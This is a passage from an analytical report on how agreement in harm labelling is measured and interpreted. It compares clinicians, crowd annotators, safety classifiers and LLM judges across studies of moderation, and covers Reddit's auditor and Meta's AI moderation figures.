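where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can treat "safe" against "severe" as a worse disagreement than "safe" against "mild". *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) chose alpha for comparing clinicians because it can handle two or more raters who use the categories unevenly. For a large set of yes-or-no labels with none missing, alpha and Fleiss's kappa are nearly identical.

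The other two measures can differ from Cohen's kappa when one group says "yes" much more often. Cohen's kappa measures how well the builder and the reviewer agree given their separate rates of 50 percent and 21 percent. The other two use a common rate of 35.5 percent, so they count the difference in rates as disagreement and give 0.32 instead of 0.38.

Combining both groups in one calculation is a more serious problem. If all four people label the 1,000 posts, and every builder differs from every reviewer as in the table, Fleiss's kappa is about 0.52. The platform has two clear definitions, but a manager would probably read that figure as a sign of one vague guideline that everybody found difficult. More training on either definition would barely change the figure.

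To avoid this, *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) proposed cross-kappa, which uses only pairs with one label from each group. When each group gives one label per item, it reduces to Cohen's kappa, so the 0.38 above is also a cross-kappa. *GRASP* (2023), a method for finding groups of annotators with different perspectives, uses the same kind of measure alongside agreement within each group. It also compares the groups' most common answers for each item. This cancels out much of the individual error, but it needs several people from each group to label every item, and reviewers' time is expensive.

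### Rare and very common labels

Two pairs of annotators can have the same percentage agreement and very different kappas. When both people say "yes" equally often, the formula simplifies to

κ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p)),

where *d* is the share of items they disagree on and *p* is the share that each labels "yes". The builders and the reviewers in the example both disagree within their group on 4 percent of posts. Suppose another pair also disagrees on 4 percent, but in an ordinary feed where each of them finds only 30 threats in 1,000 posts. They agree on 10 threats, each finds 20 that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 950. Agreement is still 96 percent, but kappa is 0.31.

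For a harm label, a low kappa despite high raw agreement is often a useful warning, though some people treat it as a defect of the measure. Here, the two annotators agreed on only 10 of the 50 posts that at least one of them considered threats. The 96 percent agreement comes almost entirely from posts that neither considered a threat. But because kappa depends on how common threats are in the sample, a kappa from a sample full of violent language is a poor guide to the kappa to expect on an ordinary feed.

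Tonneau and colleagues had annotators mark tweets for scams and for adult content. Raw agreement was above 97 percent for both, but Fleiss's kappa, averaged across eight languages, was 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams. The samples in those languages contained 1,269 tweets with adult content and 147 scams. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low kappa for scams partly to their rarity and partly to their being harder to recognise, but it is impossible to tell from kappa alone how much each factor contributes.

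A very common label has the same effect, because swapping "yes" and "no" does not change the formula. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots as mental health counsellors, using simulated clients designed to draw out harmful replies. A language model rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more counted as harmful. To check these ratings, two experts trained in counselling and psychology each judged 100 dialogues without seeing the model's scores.

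The judge agreed with the first expert on 86.8 percent of the dialogues (kappa 0.33) and with the second on 80.0 percent (kappa 0.39). When a dialogue counted as harmful only if both experts called it harmful, agreement was 77.9 percent (kappa 0.34). Lee and colleagues call this strong alignment, though they also note that such kappas count only as fair.

For the first expert, the published percentages are consistent with 75 dialogues that both the expert and the judge called harmful, 5 that only the judge did, 7 that only the expert did, and 4 that neither did. Because each called about nine in ten dialogues harmful, they would have agreed on about 80 percent by chance. The judge flagged most of the dialogues that the expert considered harmful, but also five of the nine that the expert considered harmless. With only nine harmless dialogues, the kappa estimate is also very imprecise, with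 a rough 95 percent interval from about 0 to about 0.7.

The same arithmetic suggests that the first expert called at least 15 dialogues harmful that the second did not, while the reverse happened at most five times. So the first expert seems to have used a broader idea of harm. This partly explains the judge's score of 77.9 percent against the experts' combined labels, because dialogues counted as harmless when the experts disagreed.

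### People labelling with people

Most published agreement figures for AI harm labels compare annotators within a single group, often students or paid native speakers. In *Hate Speech Moderation*, Fleiss's kappa for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral was 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. The annotators applied Twitter's written policy, had a detailed codebook, and had to redo a batch if they missed planted test items.

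*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for AIMS, a data set of chatbot prompts that six university students labelled safe or harmful. The figure comes from 225 prompts that more than one student labelled. The researchers deliberately kept only difficult prompts, those that a group of classifiers gave a 35 to 65 percent probability of being harmful. The students would probably have agreed much more often on ordinary prompts.

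The AIMS prompts came from an existing data set, WildGuardMix, so Ferrao and colleagues could also compare the students' labels with the original ones. The two differed for 27.5 percent of the prompts. The students judged 15.2 percent harmful that had been safe, and 12.3 percent safe that had been harmful. Those shares are too close together to suggest that either side simply had a broader idea of harm, even though the total amount of disagreement is large. (Retraining a classifier on the students' labels improved it slightly.)

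Written rules seem to raise agreement, as Röttger and colleagues found for hate speech. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judging censored Arabic Facebook posts reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.52 when they applied Facebook's community standards and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinion. The improvement is much smaller than in Röttger's experiment, but the annotators, posts and rules all differed.

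*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports the highest agreement among ordinary annotators, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for how harmful chatbot responses were. The same people used the same scale throughout, but alpha ranged from 0.53 for responses by Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for those by GPT-4o, so agreement depends on the material as well as on the annotators. Annotators most often disagreed about whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, which would not matter to someone who only wanted to know whether the response was dangerous.

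Teams often settle disagreements before publishing a data set, so the final labels don't show them. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 163 posts in the moderated subset and none in the safe subset. Most disagreements were about content that was rude, intolerant or threatening. A third annotator decided the disputed cases, so agreement has to be measured from the first two annotators' original, independent labels.

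### Automated judges

Language models now do much of this labelling, and researchers check them against people in the same way. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had GPT-4o label chatbot responses in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled a sample of 3,000 responses. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.67, and their kappa with the model averaged 0.64 across prompt categories.

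| Category of prompt | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Health misinformation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Harmless control prompts | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Religious hate or provocation | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Offensive or hate speech | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Political manipulation | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Gender and caste discrimination | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Misinformation or conspiracy | 0.59 | 0.71 |
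| Tricky or ambiguous prompts | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two labels are close. The version in the table penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the labels on a scale ordered unsafe, ambiguous, refusal, safe. Weighting raises kappa for misinformation from 0.59 to 0.71, so many of those disagreements were between neighbouring labels. It lowers kappa for hate speech and for harmless prompts, which suggests that more of the disagreements in those categories were between labels far apart.

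The ordering of the labels is debatable, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge that it is not strict. The label definitions also overlap, because a response counts as safe if it contains an appropriate refusal, but refusals also have their own label. A person and a model could therefore choose different labels for "I can't help with that" even if they agree about whether it is harmful. In a separate check of 400 responses, the researchers found 33 unsafe ones that had been marked safe and 15 harmless ones marked unsafe, so missed harm was the more common error.

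An average can hide one label that works badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three language models with a human consensus in judging how chatbots respond to people showing signs of psychosis. The models' overall kappas were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75. On individual criteria, such as whether a response validates a delusion or embellishes it, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

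*PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how chatbots refuse requests from people in distress, reports kappas of 0.56 to 0.61 between model and human ratings. When rating whether a response was psychologically well grounded, the model gave higher scores than both human raters, by an average of 0.56 points over one and 0.94 over the other. The researchers suspect that the raters judged each response against psychological theory in general, while the model assessed whether it was reasonable given the little that the user had said. They did not test this, but if they are right, the raters and the model applied different standards under the same written criterion.

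Automated judges also disagree with each other. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran three widely used safety classifiers on the same chatbot answers to dangerous questions. The kappa between Meta's LlamaGuard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard was 0.66. Google's ShieldGemma had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two.

LlamaGuard flagged 14 percent of the answers, ShieldGemma 17 percent and WildGuard 20 percent. These overall rates were fairly similar, but the differences are much larger within categories.

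| Subject of the question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, but has no policy specifically about fraud. It almost never flags answers about scams, but it flags about twice as many answers about chemical weapons as LlamaGuard does. These differences largely cancel out in the total, so anyone who compared only the totals would miss them, as with the song lyrics and veiled warnings.

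Indira Saravanan and Fraser call an answer unsafe if at least two of the three classifiers flag it. For most subjects, any two are enough, but for fraud, LlamaGuard and WildGuard must in practice both flag the answer. Fraud therefore has a stricter test than most other subjects, although nobody chose to make it stricter.

### Clinicians

Professional training does not guarantee agreement either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations, and they agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time.

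OpenAI calls this fair reliability but gives no kappa. The percentages would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54 if half the responses were undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were. Because the clinicians were judging the chatbot's replies, the figures do not show how well they would agree on which users were at risk.

Two studies of psychiatrists reached almost opposite results. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists labeled 20 online posts using a written scale with four levels of suicide risk. Their weighted kappas were between 0.94 and 0.96, and no two psychiatrists differed by more than one level on any post. The paper concludes only that clinicians other than the scale's author can understand it. Twenty posts is a very small sample, and one person assigned the other 496 labels in the data set.

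In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used eight five-point scales to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.15 overall and highest for active listening, at 0.21.

The lowest alpha, −0.20, was for how well the chatbot made its limits clear. A negative alpha means the psychiatrists' scores were further apart than they would be if all the scores were shuffled at random. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

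Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high scores only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Each had applied a clear rule consistently, much like the builders and reviewers on the invented platform. Averaging their scores would give about 3, a score neither would have chosen for most of the responses.

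The two studies are compatible, because estimating a person's risk from a post is a different task from judging a chatbot's reply, and a weighted kappa counts a one-level difference as only a small disagreement. But a company that asked psychiatrists to define a label could get very different results depending on which psychiatrists it asked and how precisely it worded the question.

### Builders and working reviewers

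None of these studies compares the people who wrote a taxonomy with the people whose job is to act on its labels. They compare annotators with annotators, experts with experts, or models with either. *Beyond the Flag* comes close by testing whether other psychiatrists can apply one colleague's scale, but they were labelling posts for research, not deciding what to do about a patient. OpenAI wrote its own descriptions of good and bad responses and had outside clinicians rate the responses, but the published figure measures how often the clinicians agreed with each other. A figure for how often they agreed with OpenAI would be closer to the missing comparison.

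Tonneau and colleagues compared annotators' labels for a sample of tweets with what later happened to those tweets on Twitter. Five months after the tweets were posted, only 20 percent of those labelled hateful under Twitter's policy were gone, compared with 56 percent of the scams. Many of the tweets may never have reached a reviewer, so these figures do not show that Twitter's reviewers had a narrower idea of hate speech than the annotators. Users may also have deleted some of the missing tweets themselves.

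A platform could measure the gap between builders and reviewers, but not from its ordinary records alone, because reviewers mostly see posts that the classifier has flagged. If the invented platform's classifier reproduced the builders' labels perfectly, reviewers would receive the 500 posts that the builders call threats and confirm 200 of them. Kappa would be 0 whatever the reviewers decided, because the builders' label is "threat" for every post in this set, which makes observed agreement and chance agreement equal. The 10 posts that only reviewers consider threats would never reach them. The records would make the classifier look wrong 60 percent of the time and would not show that its builders would call every flag correct.

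The company would therefore need to mix unflagged posts into the queue, without marking them, and give some posts to two reviewers, much as hospitals have a second coder recode a sample of records. It would also need at least two builders to label the same posts. Threats are rare in an ordinary feed, so a random sample would contain too few to measure agreement on them reliably. Oversampling posts that mention violence would help, but the resulting kappa would apply to that sample and not to the whole platform.

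## Telling mistakes from unclear rules and from differences in values

Suppose the invented platform runs this comparison and gets the kappa of 0.38 between builders and reviewers. That shows the two groups disagree, but not what to do about it. The reviewers may have misunderstood the task and judged the reply to each message instead of the message itself. The guideline may not mention jokes. Or the reviewers may know that the builders count jokes, but think it wrong to punish friends for joking. Any of these could produce the same 310 disagreements and the same kappa, but retraining the reviewers would fix only the first.

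### Three causes of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes along these lines. The researchers, from Apple and Harvard, studied how people and language models label a chatbot's output as safe or unsafe.

An operational failure occurs when annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, for example by labelling a whole conversation when the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. The remedy is better training and quality control. Policy ambiguity means that the wording leaves room for interpretation. A ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether a teacher may quote some in a lesson, and training will not help until somebody clarifies the ban. Value pluralism means that annotators understand the task and the rule but disagree about what is harmful. The company then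 has to deliberate about whose views the label should reflect and how to accommodate the others.

Most projects settle disagreements by majority vote, which treats all three causes alike. An outvoted annotator counts as wrong whether they misread the instructions or objected to the rule.

Oesterling and colleagues caution that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a rule usually means choosing between values. Their example is a policy that asks for outputs to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone making that more precise would have to decide whose idea of equality to write down. Likewise, before adding a line to clarify its guideline about jokes between friends, the invented platform would have to decide whether players should put up with such jokes.

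### Modelling each annotator's rules

Asking annotators for their reasons takes a lot of their time, and psychologists have long known that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. To find the cause of a disagreement, Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels that annotator has already given, and call the result an Annotator Policy Model.

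The method starts with a list of 483 concepts. To build it, the researchers used GPT-4o to list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails. They then removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest, and GPT-4o named each group. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition".

Next, software measures how close each text is in meaning to each of 483 concepts. It records the result as a row of digits, with a 1 for each of the closest concepts (about ten per text on average) and a 0 for the rest. A text's row is the same for every annotator, so a difference between two annotators' models has to come from their labels.

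The last step fits a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version is a weighted sum:

P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₄₈₃z₄₈₃), with every w ≥ 0.

Here each z is 1 if the text contains that concept and 0 if not, each w is the weight the annotator seems to give it, and σ converts the total into a probability. The constant b is negative, so the model classifies a text as safe unless the total weight of its concepts is enough to offset b. The other version is a list of rules, and a text that meets any one of them is classified as unsafe. In the rules fitted to GPT-4o's labels, "weaponry" is enough alone, while "drug consumption methods" counts only together with another concept such as "substances". In the rules fitted to the labels of Qwen3-4b, a smaller model from Alibaba, "drug consumption methods" is enough alone.

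Defaulting to "safe" keeps the models short and rules out absurd rules such as "unsafe because it does not mention food". It also means that no concept can make a text safer, so a model of the invented platform's reviewers could not contain the rule "a threat, unless it is a joke". It would need a feature that serious threats have and jokes lack, such as a time and place.

The researchers intended the concepts to record facts and leave the judgement to the annotator. Many concepts, such as "firearms", do this, but the list also includes "poor judgment" and "offensive content". In the published models for WildGuardMix, "offensive content" has the largest weight for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b, but a reader can't tell from this what either one counts as offensive.

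### How well the models predict

The main tests used five language models as annotators. The Annotator Policy Models correctly predicted 71 to 83 percent of an annotator's labels on BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, and 74 to 80 percent on WildGuardMix. The figure of over 80 percent in the paper's abstract is true only for some annotators on BeaverTails. Of the texts that an annotator had called unsafe, the rule lists caught only 47 to 78 percent on BeaverTails and 48 to 62 percent on WildGuardMix.

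Any two of the five annotators disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the BeaverTails texts. The models' errors, at 17 to 29 percent, are about as common as the disagreements the models are supposed to explain, or more common. When two annotators' models are compared, some errors will be the same in both and cancel out, but the rest could look like a difference in policy.

The method does find a large difference. In a controlled test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The first model relied on drug concepts and the second on weapon concepts, as they should have. It is less clear whether the method could find a difference as small as a disagreement about jokes.

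A model can also predict well for the wrong reasons. The WildGuardMix rules for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b classify any text about vaccination as unsafe, which is probably an accident of the data. To check for this, Oesterling and colleagues took texts that an annotator had labelled unsafe, identified the concepts behind the model's prediction, and had GPT-4o remove those concepts with as few edits as possible. If the concepts had driven the annotator's decision, the annotator should label the edited text safe.

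A large share of the labels changed, and the models matched the annotators on most of the edited texts. But some labels changed for another reason. In one case GPT-4o, which was also the annotator, left the instructions for a petrol bomb intact, added a note that they were fictional, and then labelled them safe. An Annotator Policy Model cannot represent the effect of that note, because nothing in the model can count towards a safe label.

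### People rating chatbot replies

The researchers then used DICES, a public data set of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation has ratings from 123 people and a reference label from safety experts. The raters' task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. The researchers drew up a separate list of 54 concepts for this data, some of which describe what the user or the chatbot was doing, such as "model: changing the subject". They fitted a rule list to each rater's labels and another to the experts' labels, and looked for rules that appeared only in the rater's list.

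Three patterns stood out. Some raters marked a reply unsafe whenever the user had behaved harmfully, even if the chatbot responded well, and the researchers class this as an operational failure. Others marked replies unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called both of these kinds of reply safe, but the researchers found that the policy did not clearly cover either and class both patterns as ambiguity. They do not report how many of the 123 raters showed each pattern.

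The researchers looked for differences in values by fitting models to the majority label within each age, gender, education and ethnic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to the wonders of nature. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education considered this unsafe, but those with no more than a high school education did not. The researchers claim no causal link between group membership and values.

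The flat-Earth reply changes the subject, which was classed as ambiguity when individual raters were compared with the experts. Here the comparison is between age groups, and the labels alone would look the same whether older raters had read an unclear instruction differently or cared less about correcting false beliefs. Even the operational failure is an inference, because a rater could understand the task and still believe that a friendly answer to a hateful user is unsafe.

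Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why. They also give no accuracy figures for the models of individual raters, each of which is based on only 350 labels. Their method is best seen as a way to choose what to ask people about. A company that learned that its reviewers object to follow-up questions could ask them why, which would take much less work than asking for a reason with every label.

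### Checking decisions against the written rules

If a company has a written policy, it can also check whether the policy supports a decision, regardless of what the moderator decided. O'Herlihy and Català (2026) tried this at Reddit, where they work, in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*. Reddit has rules for the whole platform, and each community adds its own. These rules often allow a moderator either to remove a post or to leave it up. If the moderator removes it and a model approves it, the disagreement counts as an error in an agreement score, even though both followed the rules.

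In this design, one language model proposes to remove or approve a post. A second model, the auditor (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), receives the post, the rules, the community's precedents and the proposal. It writes out its reasoning, cites a rule, rates the weight of the precedents and states whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. It then grades the proposal as clearly supported, plausibly supported or indefensible. A decision counts as defensible if it gets either of the top two grades, and as ambiguous if the opposite decision could also be supported.

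The study covers more than 193,000 decisions across four samples. None of the decisions affected a live post. The main comparison uses two of the samples, a random one that resembles Reddit's ordinary traffic and a balanced one that contains extra contested cases.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| Agreement with moderators (F1) | 45.7% | 54.3% |
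| Defensible | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Gap | 46.6 points | 33 points |
| Ambiguous | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| "False negatives" judged defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The gap is partly a result of comparing two different kinds of figure. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of posts that both the model and the moderator removed, and FP and FN are the two kinds of disagreement. Posts that both approved do not appear in it at all, whereas the defensible share covers every decision. In the balanced sample the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 of the 19,899 posts, so they agreed on 66 percent. Measured against that, the gap is about 21 points instead of 33.

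Approvals are also easier to defend than removals, because a removal needs a rule that authorises it, while an approval needs only the absence of a violation. A model that approved almost everything could therefore score well on defensibility and badly on F1.

The 80 percent figure is correct, but the term "false negative" is misleading. A false negative would be a post that the model approved and the moderator removed, while the published count for the balanced sample, 5,449 out of 6,760, includes disagreements in both directions. The auditor judged the remaining 1,311 to be the model's errors.

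Those 5,449 cases still include both cases where the rules allowed either outcome and cases where the moderator enforced a norm that the community had never written down. O'Herlihy and Català don't report how many there are of each, though cases of the second kind call for writing the norm down or deciding that moderators should stop enforcing it. An unwritten norm may well express what the community values, so this method doesn't separate differences in values from unclear wording either.

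The measures are more useful for comparing communities. Among 270 communities with at least 25 audited decisions, 165 had highly defensible decisions and little ambiguity. In another 40, only 68 percent of decisions were defensible on average. In the other 65, an average of 92 percent were defensible but 23 percent were ambiguous. O'Herlihy and Català see no need to retrain the model for these 65, because the uncertainty comes from the communities' rules.

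O'Herlihy and Català accept such uncertainty because, in their view, broad principles let moderators deal with situations that nobody foresaw, and very specific rules create loopholes. Oesterling and colleagues would instead clarify the policy to reduce ambiguity. O'Herlihy and Català would automate decisions only in communities where at least 90 percent are defensible and no more than 15 percent are ambiguous, and would leave decisions in other communities to people.

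### The auditor's own reading

An auditor, like a moderator, has to interpret the rules before applying them, so the 80 percent figure might show only that Gemini interprets Reddit's rules differently than its moderators do. O'Herlihy and Català anticipate this objection and offer four replies.

The paper first argues that an auditor biased towards the moderation model would have found few of its decisions defensible. This seems backwards, because a biased auditor would find most of them defensible, as this one did. The risk of bias is real, since an appendix describes Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as both moderator and auditor on the balanced sample, and the paper warns that a shared model can inflate the auditor's scores.

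The published figures also imply that the auditor accepted about 91 percent of the decisions that matched the moderator's and 81 percent of those that contradicted the moderator's. Rules that often permit either outcome would produce this pattern, but so would an auditor that accepts most of what it receives. One could test this by submitting the moderator's decisions on the same posts, without revealing whose they were, and counting how often the auditor accepted those too.

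Their best evidence is a survey in which 121 respondents rated how defensible the decisions were in 30 cases. The respondents' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's, so both put the cases in roughly the same order. But they could still draw the line between defensible and indefensible decisions in different places, and that line determines whether the figure is 80 percent or 50.

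The third reply is an experiment on r/AskReddit, a large community. The auditor assessed the same 37,286 decisions under three versions of the rules: titles only, short descriptions, and the full text including exceptions. The ambiguous share fell from 18.2 percent to 8.8 and then 7.4, while the defensible share rose only slightly, from 97.4 percent to 98.1. This is good evidence that the auditor responds to the wording of the rules and that titles alone leave much unspecified. But a reader who misinterpreted the rules would probably also become more certain after reading more text.

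Finally, O'Herlihy and Català point out that the auditor's scores varied most between runs on the cases it called ambiguous. Both measurements come from the same auditor, so they cannot show that its reading is right. They ran 100 cases 1,000 times each, half of them chosen because the verdict had changed before. At the lowest randomness setting, 44 of the 100 cases received the "indefensible" grade in between 10 and 90 percent of runs, so the auditor's grades on contested posts often change from one run to the next.

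The study makes a convincing case that a model can disagree with a moderator without being wrong, but how often that happens at Reddit is much less certain.

### Meta's 13 percent

The same question applies to Meta's claim that its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people. The full statement, quoted by Harrison Dupré, limits this figure to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content" and says the systems also find 10 percent more actual violations. The figures come from internal tests, according to heise online, and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates those tests to the period since March 2026. Thirteen percent fewer means 87 mistakes for every 100 that people made, but the statement does not give the underlying error rates.

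The statement also does not identify whose answers counted as correct. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deploying it. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates the share of its enforcement actions that were correct by having people relabel a sample, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties. Meta acknowledges that these people make mistakes too. The company has not said that the 13 percent came from either procedure, but both suggest that the reference labels come from a select group of its own reviewers.

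On the invented platform, whether an AI system or a reviewer seemed more accurate would depend on which group's labels counted as correct. Suppose the AI labels the 1,000 posts just as the second builder did. It makes 40 mistakes when scored against the first builder's labels, and a reviewer makes 310. If the same answers are scored against another reviewer's labels, the AI makes 310 mistakes and the reviewer makes 40.

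Meta's AI may also have had an advantage in the test, because its training data included reviewers' past decisions on appeals, as heise online reports. If the people who decide appeals read the rules the same way as those who supply the reference labels, the AI had learned the reading it was tested against, while an outsourced moderator had only the guideline. That would be a good result for Meta if it wants to enforce the experienced reviewers' reading, but it would not show that ordinary reviewers had misapplied their instructions.

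Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows how much a change in labelling can alter a statistic. The estimated share of Instagram views that involved nudity or sexual activity rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how people labelled the samples. The estimate measures how common the content is, not how often reviewers make mistakes. Meta also plans to use AI to help produce these estimates, so in future some of the reference labels may come from an AI.

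Some Meta staff told the Financial Times that the systems still remove or hide harmless posts and that the company lacks adequate measures of their performance, which Meta denies. Staff who complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance outside English also said that wrongly affected users find it harder than before to reach anyone who can help. Meta replies that users can appeal. It had announced in March that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online.

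The staff and the company could both be right about accuracy, since 13 percent is an average. Suppose 80 of every 100 mistakes people made in the test were on English posts and 20 were on posts in other languages. If the AI made 25 percent fewer mistakes in English and 35 percent more in the other languages, it would make 60 and 27, or 87 in all.

There is little outside evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The count depends on which cases the group learns about, and it does not show how many of those accounts had broken Meta's rules.

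## How a label steers what a reviewer does

A reviewer often sees a post only because a classifier has flagged it. The label can determine which queue the post goes into and how soon somebody reads it. If the review tool displays the label, the reviewer also sees a suggested answer. Confirming the label may bring a fixed consequence, such as a suspension or a report to the police. If classifier builders and reviewers define the label differently, the mismatch does different damage in each case.

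### Queues and priority

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag ChatGPT conversations that may break the company's rules, and trained staff then read them together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The staff can dismiss a flag, give it low priority, ban the user or pass the case on for more detailed investigation. Which conversations staff read therefore depends largely on what the flag covers.

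The category can also determine whether a moderator sees a conversation. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* summarises rules that OpenAI published in 2025. Under these rules, ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal intent to professional help, and OpenAI does not contact the police about them. Conversations that show an intent to harm someone else go to moderators, who may alert the police. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he wants to die and that his wife is coming with him. If the classifier labels this only as self-harm, it may never reach a moderator who would have seen the threat to his wife. Checkboxes route child abuse reports in the United States in a similar way.

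Suppose the classifier on the invented platform reproduces the builders' labels and sends 500 of the 1,000 posts to an urgent queue. The reviewers consider 200 of the queued posts threats. If they can read 250 posts per shift, in random order, they will reach about 100 of those 200, and the rest will wait for the next shift. The message about the knife has an even chance of having to wait. A queue built on the reviewers' narrower definition would hold 210 posts, which they could finish in one shift. Sorting the longer queue by the classifier's score would not help much, since blunt jokes can score as high as serious threats.

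If reviewers define a category more broadly than the classifier's builders do, some posts that fit the reviewers' definition never reach them. Reviewers might count "I know where your son goes to school" as a threat when the builders do not. The reviewers could then confirm every flag in their queue, and the platform's records would look excellent, while veiled threats like this one stayed online unless another user reported them.

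### Suggested answers

People who see a plausible answer before giving their own tend to stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a language model's suggestions change the labels people choose.

Their material consisted mainly of 200 excerpts from group conversations held in New York in 2022 about vaccines and community support during the pandemic. The 20 labels were themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "not wanting to get the virus". The material was not harmful content, but the task resembles moderation in that the labels are open to interpretation, and annotators working without help reached only low to medium agreement.

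The full experiment involved 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. Five people labelled each excerpt in each version of the task, and nobody took part in more than one version. A control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of "suggested tags" below the excerpt, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth found the suggested labels already highlighted on the form. GPT-4 had produced the suggestions, and the researchers counted how many of its labels the annotators also chose.

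| Annotators who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover all three ways of presenting the suggestions, so telling annotators that the list came from AI did not deter them from using it. Annotators gave unanimous answers most often when the labels were highlighted in advance. Suggestions also changed how common some themes appeared to be. A majority of annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with the plain list.

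Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without them. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for the difference. Schroeder and colleagues cite an earlier study of SenseMate, a tool for coding interviews and similar material, whose users also took longer when it offered suggestions.

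In the New York experiments, all the groups of annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task than the control group, with small to medium differences. Their actual understanding seems to have been no different. The researchers had mixed in test questions on which earlier annotators had nearly all agreed, and people failed about 12 percent of these, with no significant difference between groups. In a smaller replication with conversations from Boston, suggestions again did not make annotators faster, but they did raise ratings on three of the four questions about confidence and understanding.

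The suggestions had little effect on some labels. For discussions of life after the pandemic, GPT-4's F1 score against the annotators' majority labels was 0.81 whether or not annotators saw the plain list of suggestions. People and the model had agreed most on this theme without suggestions, so there was less to change. For "unmet community needs", the score rose only from 0.45 to 0.55, so people did not accept every suggestion.

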